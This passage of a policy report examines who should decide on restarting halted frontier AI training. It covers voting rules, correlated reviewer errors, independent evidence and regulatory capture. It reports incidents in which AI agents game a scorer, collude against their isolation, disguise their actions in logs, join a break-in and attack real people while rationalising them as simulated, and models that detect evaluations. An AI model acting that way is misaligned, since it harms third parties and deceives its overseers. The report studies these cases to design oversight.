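| Scher and colleagues | The Technical Body | The United States, China and any later Council members | The limit stays |
| Finke | A new organisation | The treaty's members, or a chosen subset | The halt lapses after five years unless members extend it |
| AI Futures Project | Either government | The United States and China | The ceiling presumably stays, but new techniques remain legal |

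### Why inspectors report and governments decide

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does similar work under the treaty that bans chemical weapons. At both agencies, professional staff establish the facts and member governments decide how to respond. IAEA inspectors report through their Director General to a board of 35 countries, which voted 27 to 3 in February 2006 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. In April 2020, OPCW investigators concluded that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons three years earlier. A year later, the member states voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights.

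The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows how an agency's finding can lift restrictions. Governments negotiated a list of steps that Iran had to take, including removing about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and shipping most of its enriched uranium abroad. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA reported that Iran had completed them, and most UN sanctions ended the same day. The inspectors had no discretion over the sanctions, because governments had already decided what would follow from their report. Under the deal, the sanctions would return if one of the main parties complained of a serious breach, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this clause in 2025.

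There are good reasons to separate inspection from decisions about restrictions. Countries let inspectors into sensitive sites partly because they expect the inspectors only to report what they find. If inspectors could also impose or lift restrictions, countries would have more reason to obstruct, bribe or threaten them. An agency also has no army or customs service, so it depends on governments to enforce its decisions. Lifting a restriction means accepting some risk, which is a political choice that inspectors have no special authority to make.

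The division would work less well for AI. Inspectors can count chips and check how much compute a run used, much as they count centrifuges, but they can't measure in advance whether a larger model would be safe. The Technical Body in the MIRI draft would mostly test models below the limit, so its evidence about larger ones would be indirect. A Council without its own experts might simply follow the Technical Body's advice.

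The MIRI draft also departs from the IAEA model by giving national inspectors a veto over individual runs. The United States and China would each also use their own intelligence agencies to check compliance, and the Technical Body would have to share everything it learned with both governments. This is sensible when neither government trusts the other, but the two could come to the Council with different facts as well as different opinions.

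An international agency might at least find staff more easily than national regulators do now. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and a long halt would put many of them out of work. These researchers would understand frontier training well, but some would probably want to return to it, so the agency would need rules about what work its staff could do after a restart.

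### Countries without a vote

The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people. Under the MIRI draft, every other member would have to move its large clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities, and countries outside the agreement would lose access to such chips. A country that tried to build superintelligence could face sabotage or military attack. Yet no other country could vote on raising the limit unless the two founders, the United States and China, admitted it to the Council.

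Scher and colleagues defend the small Council, arguing that it can act quickly and that no agreement would work without the two leading powers. Neither power seems likely to let others outvote it, either. In 1946 the United States proposed an international atomic authority, with no great-power veto over punishments for violations. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it expected America's allies to dominate the authority.

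Alexander describes other countries under Plan A as observers who would hardly have a vote but would get access to the most capable AI, data centers on their territory and a share of the wealth. That could appeal to them. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from a security policy center in Geneva, notes that India and many countries in the Global South focus on who has access to frontier models, and under what conditions. But a government can welcome access to AI and still object to having no say over a restart that might kill its citizens. An agreement could let a large group of these countries block a restart without giving them the power to order one.

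Another option is a system centered on the United Nations, which the Beijing-based World Internet Conference proposes in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. Nearly every country would have a voice, but if enforcement depended on the Security Council, the United States and China could each veto it.

### Pressure on the agency

The OPCW's history shows how a powerful member can control an agency's staff. In 2002 the United States, which paid 22% of the budget, accused the first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, of mismanagement and campaigned to remove him. Bustani said the United States objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have led to inspections there. Member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled the following year that the dismissal was unlawful,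 but he did not get his job back.

Under the MIRI draft, the Council would fund the Technical Body and could recall its Director-General. Because the Council acts by consensus, neither the United States nor China could recall the Director-General alone, so the Director-General would have better protection than Bustani had. That protection would disappear if both governments wanted to resume development, as they might if they suspected that another country was secretly building superintelligence. The Director-General's strongest remaining power would be to publish the Technical Body's test results, which the draft allows when this may be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. But a Director-General who published them against the wishes of both governments could expect to be dismissed.

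Companies could also influence the agency indirectly, through the national officials who supply its information. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay about how an AI treaty might fail, imagines Chinese regulators under pressure from AI companies and local officials. The regulators underreport one training run, then allow a deliberately weak test of a model, and such concessions add up until a company is close to superintelligence. The same could happen in the United States. An agency that relied on national reports would need to check some of them itself, without telling the national regulator in advance which ones.

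### If a member restarts anyway

Suppose China suspects that an American company has secretly begun a forbidden training run. Under the MIRI draft, China could demand an explanation, and the United States would have to give one within five days. China could also request a short-notice inspection, but the Council would have to approve it by consensus, so the United States could block it. Scher and colleagues modeled this procedure on the chemical weapons treaty, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members vote to stop it within 12 hours. An AI agreement should keep the treaty's rule, although governments might still not use the procedure, since none requested such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

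As written, the draft would also let the United States block a finding that it had broken the agreement. The Council could order a smaller country to give up its chips, or call for sanctions against it, but it could do almost nothing against one of its own members. Enforcement would fall to the other power. Any member with credible evidence could sabotage or seize the offending chips or, as a last resort, attack the data center, and the Council would review the action only afterwards. A threat to do this is either very dangerous or hard to believe when both countries have nuclear weapons.

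Both proposals include ways to make a restart physically harder. Scher and colleagues mention shared control of AI chips, like the keys Finke describes. In Plan A, each power puts its new data centers where its rival could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each would destroy its own chips to keep the other from capturing them.

In the discussion under *Is it Actually a Deal?*, the essay's critic of Plan A doubts that the threat to destroy everyone's chips would deter governments as nuclear weapons do. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but the warning that AI has become dangerous might come from experts who are known for disagreeing. A government might also destroy the chips for an unrelated reason, such as expecting its rival's economy to suffer more. Inspectors whom both sides trusted could make a mistaken attack less likely by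 establishing whether a forbidden run had begun, even if they couldn't tell how dangerous it was.

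## Choosing the voting rule and what happens if nobody decides

Most voting rules fall somewhere between two extremes. Under the MIRI draft, one government could keep frontier development stopped by objecting. In the company pauses of 2026, a developer could restart its own work once it was confident enough to do so.

A group deciding whether to lift a halt can err by letting development resume while the danger remains or by keeping it stopped after the danger has passed. Requiring more votes for a restart makes premature restarts rarer but needless delay more common. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analyses the same trade-off for organisations that accept or reject projects.

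### The unilateralist's curse

Imagine that five companies have halted the same kind of training, each can restart alone, and all want what is best for everyone. Each company estimates the danger, and some estimates are too low. The company with the lowest estimate restarts first, so the most optimistic company decides when the halt ends, even if the other four are right. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. It can happen even if nobody is selfish or reckless, and it gets worse as more companies gain the ability to restart.

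If all five companies must agree, the problem is reversed and the most pessimistic company decides. Bostrom and colleagues cite treaties that take effect only once every signatory has ratified them. They also cite a Norse myth in which the god Baldr could leave the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused.

Companies could correct for the curse individually by demanding a safety margin before they restart. In one version of the model, where a typical error is one unit, two companies should each wait until their own estimate is 0.54 units above the acceptable level, and four companies should each wait until theirs is a full unit above. But each company would have to know how many others could restart and trust them to be equally careful. Voting is simpler, and in the model, obeying a majority vote works nearly as well as knowing the truth.

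The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people already face strong pressure to conform, and that those who defied it, such as Harriet Tubman, often did great good. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory but points out that institutions usually control the problem. For example, a researcher can safely promote a doubtful drug because later trials will probably catch its side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and gives future AI as a case of all three.

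### Five judges

Suppose five judges must decide whether Corvid's training run is safe enough to resume. Each judge estimates the run's safety on a scale where zero is the lowest acceptable level, and approves if the estimate is above zero. Each estimate is the true level plus an independent, normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of one unit.

If the run's true safety is one unit below the acceptable level, each judge approves with probability 0.159. When any one judge can allow a restart, the run stays stopped only if all five object, so the chance of a wrong restart is 1 − 0.841⁵, or about 58%. When a restart requires unanimity, all five must wrongly approve, so the chance is 0.159⁵, or about 0.01%. If true safety is one unit above the acceptable level, each judge approves with probability 0.841.

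| Approvals needed | Chance that the unsafe run restarts | Chance that the safe run restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 58% | Almost 100% |
| 2 of 5 | 18% | 99.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 3% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.3% | 82% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.01% | 42% |

Moving from a majority to unanimity would prevent about 3 wrong restarts in every 100 unsafe cases, but it would also block about 55 more restarts in every 100 safe ones. Adding judges works better. With fifteen equally skilled judges and nine approvals required, an unsafe run would restart about 0.01% of the time and a safe one more than 99% of the time, provided the judges' errors are independent.

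### When the judges make the same mistake

Now suppose Corvid's monitoring software missed several of the model's attempts to escape, and all five judges rely on its logs. If this shared flaw is the only source of error, the judges all approve or all refuse. The unsafe run then restarts about 16% of the time under every voting rule, even with five hundred judges. That includes unanimity, which let through one unsafe run in 10,000 when the judges' errors were independent.

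Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that as such a jury grows, its chance of reaching the right verdict approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, more jurors looking at the same hair won't help. Anyone ruling on a restart may be in a similar position, because the developer holds most of the data.

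Errors can also overlap partially. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) tested 28 AI models by having them approve or reject items such as factual claims and computer programs. Errors from openly available models of different families had an average correlation of about 0.6, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. For repeated answers from the same model, the correlation was close to 1, so taking the majority of three answers hardly improved accuracy.

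If the errors of Corvid's five judges had a correlation of 0.6, the unsafe run would restart about 12% of the time under majority rule, up from 3%, and 2.4% of the time under unanimity, up from 0.01%. A formula in the same paper implies that even an unlimited number of such judges would be wrong about 10% of the time under majority rule. Human experts may share more or fewer errors than AI models do, but a regulator that uses AI reviewers shouldn't count several copies of one model as separate votes.

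*When Consensus Acquits* discusses the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, and argues that a unanimous verdict can deserve less trust than one with dissent when someone may have gained control of the judges.

### Setting the rule by the cost of each error

To choose among the rules, a legislator has to decide how bad each error is. The expected cost of a rule is:

(chance the run is unsafe × chance the rule restarts an unsafe run × cost of a wrong restart) + (chance the run is safe × chance the rule blocks a safe run × cost of needless delay)

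Suppose Corvid's run is equally likely to be one unit above or below the acceptable level, and needless delay counts as a loss of 1. If a wrong restart also counts as a loss of 1, majority rule is best, with an expected loss of 0.03. If a wrong restart counts as a loss of 10, the expected loss is 0.10 under four of five, 0.17 under majority rule and 0.29 under unanimity. Four of five remains best until a wrong restart is about 150 times as bad as needless delay, and unanimity is best from there up to about 4,200 times. Above that, even five approvals would not justify a restart. Someone who thinks a wrong restart could cause human extinction may well choose a ratio that high, and should then demand much stronger evidence before any vote.

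A larger panel can require a smaller fraction of approvals, as Sah and Stiglitz show for cases where each judge is equally prone to both errors. At a ratio of 10 to 1, nine independent judges would need six approvals, and fifteen would need nine. Li and Hai found that setting the number of approvals based on the loss from each type of error, instead of always using a majority, reduced losses by about 13% in their tests. Also accounting for shared errors increased the reduction to about 16%.

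If all the judges make identical errors, changing the number of votes required doesn't change the expected loss. At a ratio of 10 to 1, following such a panel would give an expected loss of 0.87, compared with 0.50 for never restarting. The regulator could still make each judge's standard stricter. If judges approved only when their estimate was at least 1.15 units above the acceptable level, the expected loss would fall to 0.36, though more than half of safe runs would remain stopped.

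People disagree greatly about the ratio. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes the possible consequences of a wrong decision on a treaty to halt frontier AI. Wrongly continuing could mean human extinction, while wrongly halting could mean losing medical and economic benefits and falling behind countries that don't comply. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only effects on people who already exist and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. On that view, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Someone who also cares about future generations could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion. Elected politicians, rather than the judges, should decide both the ratio and the acceptable level of risk.

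The harm from waiting also depends on how people use the time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that faces some danger from its existing systems even during a pause. At the start of its main scenario, the protection gained from a month of safety research is about fifty times the danger of waiting that month. If the research achieves nothing, the pause only adds to the danger.

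### Strategy, values and repeated votes

Real judges may not vote according to their own opinions. Under unanimity, a judge's vote changes the outcome only if the other four approve. A judge with doubts might reason that four favorable opinions outweigh those doubts, and approve too. In the five-judge example, this is sensible unless a wrong restart is more than about 150 times as bad as delay. But if every doubtful judge reasons this way, five approvals no longer mean that all five judges found the run safe.

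*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that such reasoning can make a jury that must be unanimous prone to both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, and that a larger jury may convict innocent people more often. Feddersen warns in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2007) that this abstract model leaves out discussion among jurors. If jurors shared everything they knew before voting, the voting rule wouldn't matter. A regulator could reduce the problem by collecting each judge's written estimate and reasons before anyone votes.

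The five-judge example also assumes that everyone wants the same thing. A government whose companies are behind might veto a restart that it privately considers safe. Majority rule, however, lets most members approve something that harms only the minority. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) describes simulated votes on changes to a rule that several parties share. When two of three votes were enough, two parties approved a change that harmed the third. When the vote had to be unanimous and the data were unreliable, a mistaken party blocked the correct change in 32 of 200 cases.

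Repeated votes favor an applicant who can keep applying. If Corvid's run stays unsafe, the company applies every month for a year, and the judges' errors are independent from month to month, the chance of at least one wrongful approval is about 31% under majority rule and about 3% if approval takes four of the five judges. A law can limit this risk by requiring new evidence before each new vote.

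Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, study voters who can approve a project now or wait and vote again with more information. They find that the best rule is a supermajority, but they also show that it can make individual voters less cautious in the first vote, because a voter who expects a later vote to fail has less reason to wait for it.

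### If the vote fails

A supermajority rule guards against wrong restarts only if the halt continues when a vote fails. Suppose a law requires four of Corvid's five judges to agree before they can act. If the halt continues by default, four must approve a restart, and the unsafe run restarts about 0.3% of the time. If the halt lapses unless four vote to extend it, any two can end it, and the unsafe run restarts about 18% of the time. Changing only the default makes a wrong restart about 65 times as likely. If extending the halt required unanimity, any one judge could end it, and the chance of a wrong restart would rise to 58%.

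When all five judges vote and three votes are enough for either result, the default makes no difference. It matters if one seat is empty and the other four judges split evenly. Someone who benefits from the default can therefore gain by delaying an appointment or persuading a judge to stay away.

If a minority can block a decision and prefers the default, it wins by stalling. Under a treaty that lapses, like the one Finke proposes, a government that wants to resume development can question the data and keep requesting studies. Where the halt continues by default, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, a government that wants to hold back a rival can use the same tactics. Neither government has to admit it is stalling, and both can demand concessions on trade or other matters in return for their votes.

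Continuing the halt is the better default when a wrong restart could cause severe and irreversible harm, because a later vote can end a needless delay. Letting the halt lapse makes more sense for an emergency order that officials issue in a hurry on thin evidence, like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, because officials would then have to justify keeping it.

Drafters can also reduce what each side gains by refusing to compromise if they choose a default between the two extremes. For example, if a vote failed, the largest training runs could remain stopped while smaller ones resumed under inspection. If the deciders have not voted within a fixed period, the law could send the request to another named body.

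Another option is to lower the number of votes required to restart from four of five in the first year to three of five afterwards. This would prevent two judges from blocking a restart forever, but the chance of restarting the unsafe run would rise from 0.3% to 3% at each vote. A developer with the support of three judges might also spend the first year waiting instead of making repairs, so the lower threshold should apply only if the developer has produced substantial new evidence since the last vote.

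## Getting evidence the developer does not control

Corvid trained the model, keeps its logs and designed most of the tests on it, so any outside decider initially depends on evidence from the company that wants to restart. A good voting rule can't fix this if the five judges see only what Corvid shows them.

### Six points of dependence

Corvid can shape the evidence about its run at six points, which come up in this order:

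1. What to test. Corvid might offer its repaired network for inspection and leave out the monitoring software that missed the escape.
2. Which version to test. Corvid has many saved copies of the model, and the copy it gives the testers may differ from the one it wants to continue training.
3. How much access to allow. Testers who can only send the model questions learn less than testers who can also read its reasoning or switch off its safeguards.
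4. Who runs the test. If Corvid's own engineers run it, they also decide when to stop looking for faults. US aviation officials accepted this risk when they let Boeing employees certify parts of the 737 MAX.
5. Who writes up the results. The author chooses whether three failures in a thousand attempts go in the summary or in an appendix.
6. What the testers may publish. If Corvid can strike out passages, other experts can't check the decider's reasoning.

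Independence at the later points can't make up for losing it at the earlier ones. For example, a tester's freedom to publish everything doesn't correct a test run on the wrong copy of the model.

### What goes into a safety case

A safety case organizes the developer's evidence so that outsiders can follow it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases in terms of deployment, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies them to development, including training, so a company can write one for restarting development after a halt.

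Corvid's safety case would begin with a precise claim, for example that continuing this run for a month will not let the model reach an outside computer. Corvid would divide this into smaller claims: the network has no usable way out, the monitoring software would notice an attempt, and staff would stop the run in time. It would give its evidence and assumptions for each claim. A reviewer could then look for the weakest part. For instance, if one stolen password would open the network and turn off the monitoring, two of the claims could fail together.

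By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases. Its September guidelines for them cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI's call for documentation before a reinforcement learning run continues doesn't mention pre-training, the stage that Anthropic postponed in November. OpenAI admits that it is hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability", meaning that a stronger model may do things that no test of a weaker one revealed.

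A safety case makes the developer's reasoning easier to challenge, but the developer still supplies the facts. An outside reader might have questioned OpenAI's assumption that its model could not reach the internet, but only a tester with access to the system could have shown that the assumption was false.

### What METR could see at OpenAI

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face led to the most detailed public example of outsiders investigating a frontier developer. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it succeeded. Some tasks were impossible by mistake.

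METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents then found they could leave messages in a shared software store, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They believed, wrongly as far as METR knows, that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for this. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

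OpenAI had reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The two explanations call for different repairs before a restart. Better protection for the answers might stop agents from stealing them, but would do little about agents that study how people check their work.

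METR had unusually good access. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but it invited the team back twice, the second time to supply a more complete set of transcripts after the team had pointed out gaps. Until that last visit, the investigators mistook "PHASEONE", an agent's name that kept appearing in the messages, for a stage of a project.

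Even so, OpenAI controlled several of the six points. It limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also left out its planned repairs, which a decider would most need to understand before allowing a restart. OpenAI could redact almost anything that wasn't already public, and it allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the team's private report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so the team gave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable".

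METR took no payment, but it knew that its work might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and it acknowledges that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, and the report is unflattering to OpenAI, but an investigator who needs to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. In a comment under the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a reader blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and suggested compulsory investigations of incidents above a set severity, which would remove the need for an invitation. The reader proposed giving investigators the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes.

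### Evaluators who stay

Embedded evaluators would already be inside the company when something went wrong. Under Amodei's September commitment, a team from an organisation such as METR would check whether Anthropic follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Access to training matters most for a restart, because the halted model may not have finished training. OpenAI has since made its own arrangement, which *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls "somewhat embedded".

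If a regulator planned to rely on such a team at Corvid, the law should let the evaluators send their findings to the regulator before Corvid edits them, and it should bar Corvid from dismissing the evaluators during a halt. The regulator could then see trade secrets that the evaluators had to leave out of their public report.

Embedded evaluators could also check whether a company's list of incidents is complete. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior over the previous six months. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. Whoever decides whether to lift a halt needs the full log, because the total number of incidents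 can't be determined from six published reports.

### Tests that mislead honest people

The results could be wrong even if Corvid hides nothing and the regulator's own staff run every test, because the model might detect a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as people intend. This doesn't mean that the model was sure, or that it behaved differently as a result.

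A regulator could look separately at the cases where the model showed no suspicion, but at that rate only about 40 of every 1,000 would remain. If Corvid's model misbehaved in 5% of real tasks, a sample of 40 would contain no misbehavior about 13% of the time. The model might also suspect a test without writing that down.

Evaluators can mistakenly dismiss bad behavior because the model thought nothing was real. During a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, the model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in a simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.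 Other companies' models behaved similarly. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

A developer can give a regulator false logs without knowing it. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions by making it appear that they had run a different command. All the examples METR saw were small.

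Misbehaving AI agents may be getting harder to catch. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that let people catch them and found many weakening, some faster than they had expected. A law that permanently accepted one kind of evidence, such as a clean record from software that reads the model's reasoning, could soon be out of date. It would be safer to require the developer to show, before each restart, that its monitoring still catches the behavior it is meant to catch.

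### The earthquake data for Hamaoka

Chubu Electric misled the regulator about its evidence for the Hamaoka nuclear plant in Japan. The company applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors there, on a coast about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo that is at risk from very large earthquakes.

Each reactor must withstand the plant's standard ground motion, the strongest shaking an earthquake might cause at the site, as NEI Magazine's *Hamaoka safety review suspended* explains. Chubu told the Nuclear Regulation Authority that it had considered 20 possible earthquake wave patterns and used the one closest to the average, according to The Independent. It had actually used a different method and selected data that understated the risk. The company admitted that employees could have chosen the pattern deliberately to make the plant look safer and speed up the review. The Authority concluded that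 Chubu had understated the danger on purpose.

Adnkronos' *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud* dates the selection to 2018, when the Authority was examining an active fault near the plant. Its reviewers apparently didn't notice. In February 2025 a whistleblower told the Authority that Chubu had been submitting fabricated data for years, and the Authority began an investigation (Republic World, 2026). Chubu acknowledged the fabrication to the Authority in mid-December and disclosed it publicly in early January 2026.

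On 7 January the Authority announced that it had stopped the review. *Japanese nuclear power company falsified earthquake data* (van Evert, 2026) reports that it also decided to inspect Chubu's headquarters in Nagoya and demand documents. In July the Authority's staff revealed that Chubu had overwritten data after the investigation began. The Authority's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, told reporters, "We suspect there was a cover-up" (Jiji Press, *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up*, 2026). The Authority ordered an inquiry into whether executives were involved. In September Chubu announced that it would withdraw both applications.

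A reviewer checking Chubu's account would have needed the patterns that Chubu rejected as well as the one it submitted. An AI developer could similarly mislead a regulator by running a test twenty times and reporting only the best result. A law could make this harder by requiring the developer to register each test before running it and to submit every result.

### What each remedy would have caught

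Regulators have several ways to depend less on a developer's word. The Hamaoka data and the altered transcripts at OpenAI are useful test cases for these methods because in Japan a company misled its regulator, while at OpenAI agents falsified the company's own records.

| Remedy | Main cost | Hamaoka data | Altered transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own testing staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Reviewers missed it for seven years | Probably |
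| Random access | Small, once the regulator has staff | Only if the rejected patterns were still on file | Probably |
| Protected whistleblowers | Very small | Caught it after seven years | Only if an employee had noticed |
| Penalties for false statements | Very small | Might have deterred it | No |
| Rival reviewers | Risks to trade secrets and competition | Possibly | Possibly |

Testing staff are the most expensive remedy, and their salaries are only part of the cost. METR used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running AI models in its investigation. At that price, 25 similar investigations would use up the $10 million that Congress gives the American testing center each year, leaving nothing for salaries. The staff also need access before a decision to restart training. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to test models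 before release, but the decision to restart comes much earlier than release. Experts who review a company's calculations without being able to repeat them can also miss a deception for years, as happened at Hamaoka.

Government testing can be dangerous too. After the Mythos 5 incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations and promised to tighten controls on internet access, add live monitoring, and reassess how it designs its tests before resuming them. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the changes and could resume most of its evaluation work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had helped, but the institute was essentially judging its own readiness, much as OpenAI did. A regulator with its own laboratory should have another body check the laboratory's safeguards.

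With random access, inspectors choose without warning which logs, saved copies or experiments to examine. If agents had altered 7% of Corvid's transcripts, a random sample of 30 would include at least one altered transcript about 89% of the time, though the inspectors would still have to recognise it. If agents had altered only one transcript in a thousand, inspectors would need a sample of about 3,000 for a 95% chance of including an altered one.

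Random access also fails if the company can change its files before the inspectors arrive, as Chubu did during the investigation. To detect such changes, the regulator could require Corvid to send it a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code that no longer matches the logs if anyone changes them. This costs almost nothing and reveals no secrets, but it can't show that the logs were accurate in the first place.

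A whistleblower exposed the Hamaoka data after years of expert review had failed to, so protection for employees is probably the most worthwhile of the five. California's SB 53 gives special protection to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that a colleague had rerun a test until it passed might not qualify, so a law on restarts should cover everyone who works on the system, including contractors. But whistleblowers can report only what somebody inside already knows, so they could not have warned OpenAI about a way onto the internet that nobody there had noticed.

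Penalties for false statements depend on the other remedies, because somebody has to discover the falsehood first. They also have to be large enough to matter. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is about what Anthropic pays two or three entry-level employees in a year, going by the salaries Karpf saw. A regulator could threaten a harsher penalty, such as rejecting the application and making the developer start again. It should be more lenient with developers that promptly correct their own mistakes, because otherwise developers will have a reason to hide them.

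Engineers from a rival company would know where to look for faults and would have a strong incentive to find them, but also to exaggerate them. The researchers whose report led to the June export controls worked for Amazon, which builds its own models, and Anthropic disputed how much the flaw they had found mattered. A regulator could get some of the benefit at less risk by running tests that rivals propose and not showing them the results. It should not take a rival's failure to find a fault as strong reassurance, because companies that train their models in similar ways may overlook the same problems.

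## Protecting the decision from industry pressure

Good evidence doesn't guarantee a good decision. If tests show that Corvid's run is still unsafe, the company may try to persuade the regulator to accept more risk, or persuade politicians to replace the regulator. Some persuasion is legitimate and useful, because a halt can be badly designed and the company may be the first to notice.

### When is a regulator captured?

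*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines regulation as captured when it is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the regulated industry's interests, by the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore explain what the public interest required, specifically enough that others could prove them wrong. They should also show that policy moved from there toward what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended the shift and probably caused a good part of it.

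Suppose Corvid's regulator won't allow a restart until expert testers have tried 200 times to get the model out of its network and failed every time. If Corvid passes the test and the regulator lets it restart, the two simply agree, however much money Corvid makes from restarting. If Corvid argues at a public hearing that 100 attempts would be enough, it is lobbying, and the regulator should listen in case the company is right. But suppose the regulator still thinks 200 attempts are needed and settles for 100 because Corvid has threatened to spend heavily against the politicians who set the regulator's budget. If this keeps happening, Corvid has captured the regulator.

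Strictly, a single bad decision doesn't meet the definition. This is a serious gap for a halt, since one wrong restart could do most of the harm before any pattern appeared. The definition works better for judging a regulator's record than for deciding beforehand which safeguards the regulator needs.

The end of the June 2026 export controls is harder to classify. Anthropic negotiated with Lutnick and got what it wanted, but many outside experts also wanted the order lifted, so lifting it may well have served the public. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that the public interest can be defined by the purposes Congress has written into law. Lutnick gave no reasons in his first letter, so outsiders can't compare the reasons for imposing and lifting the restrictions. A law that imposes a halt should state its purpose clearly enough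 to allow that comparison.

Some economists have inferred capture from less evidence. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and it operates mainly for their benefit. His main example was trucking. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroads. Across the country, weight limits tended to be looser where trucks threatened the railroads less, where farmers owned more trucks, and where the roads were better.

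Carpenter and Moss object that Stigler inferred the purpose of a law from who gained by it. Almost every law benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will nearly always find some. A halt on new training runs would probably help companies that already sell a good model, but that alone wouldn't show that they had arranged it.

### How Japan's nuclear industry captured its regulators

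The parliamentary inquiry into the Fukushima accident found much stronger evidence. Parliament set it up in December 2011 under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician, and gave it legal power to demand documents. The inquiry interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made and that the power companies had captured their regulators.

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the Fukushima Daiichi site could cut off all the plant's electricity. The agency also knew that TEPCO had taken no measures against this, but gave the company no specific instructions. TEPCO had planned to finish checking the plant against new earthquake guidelines by 2009, then privately postponed the work until 2016.

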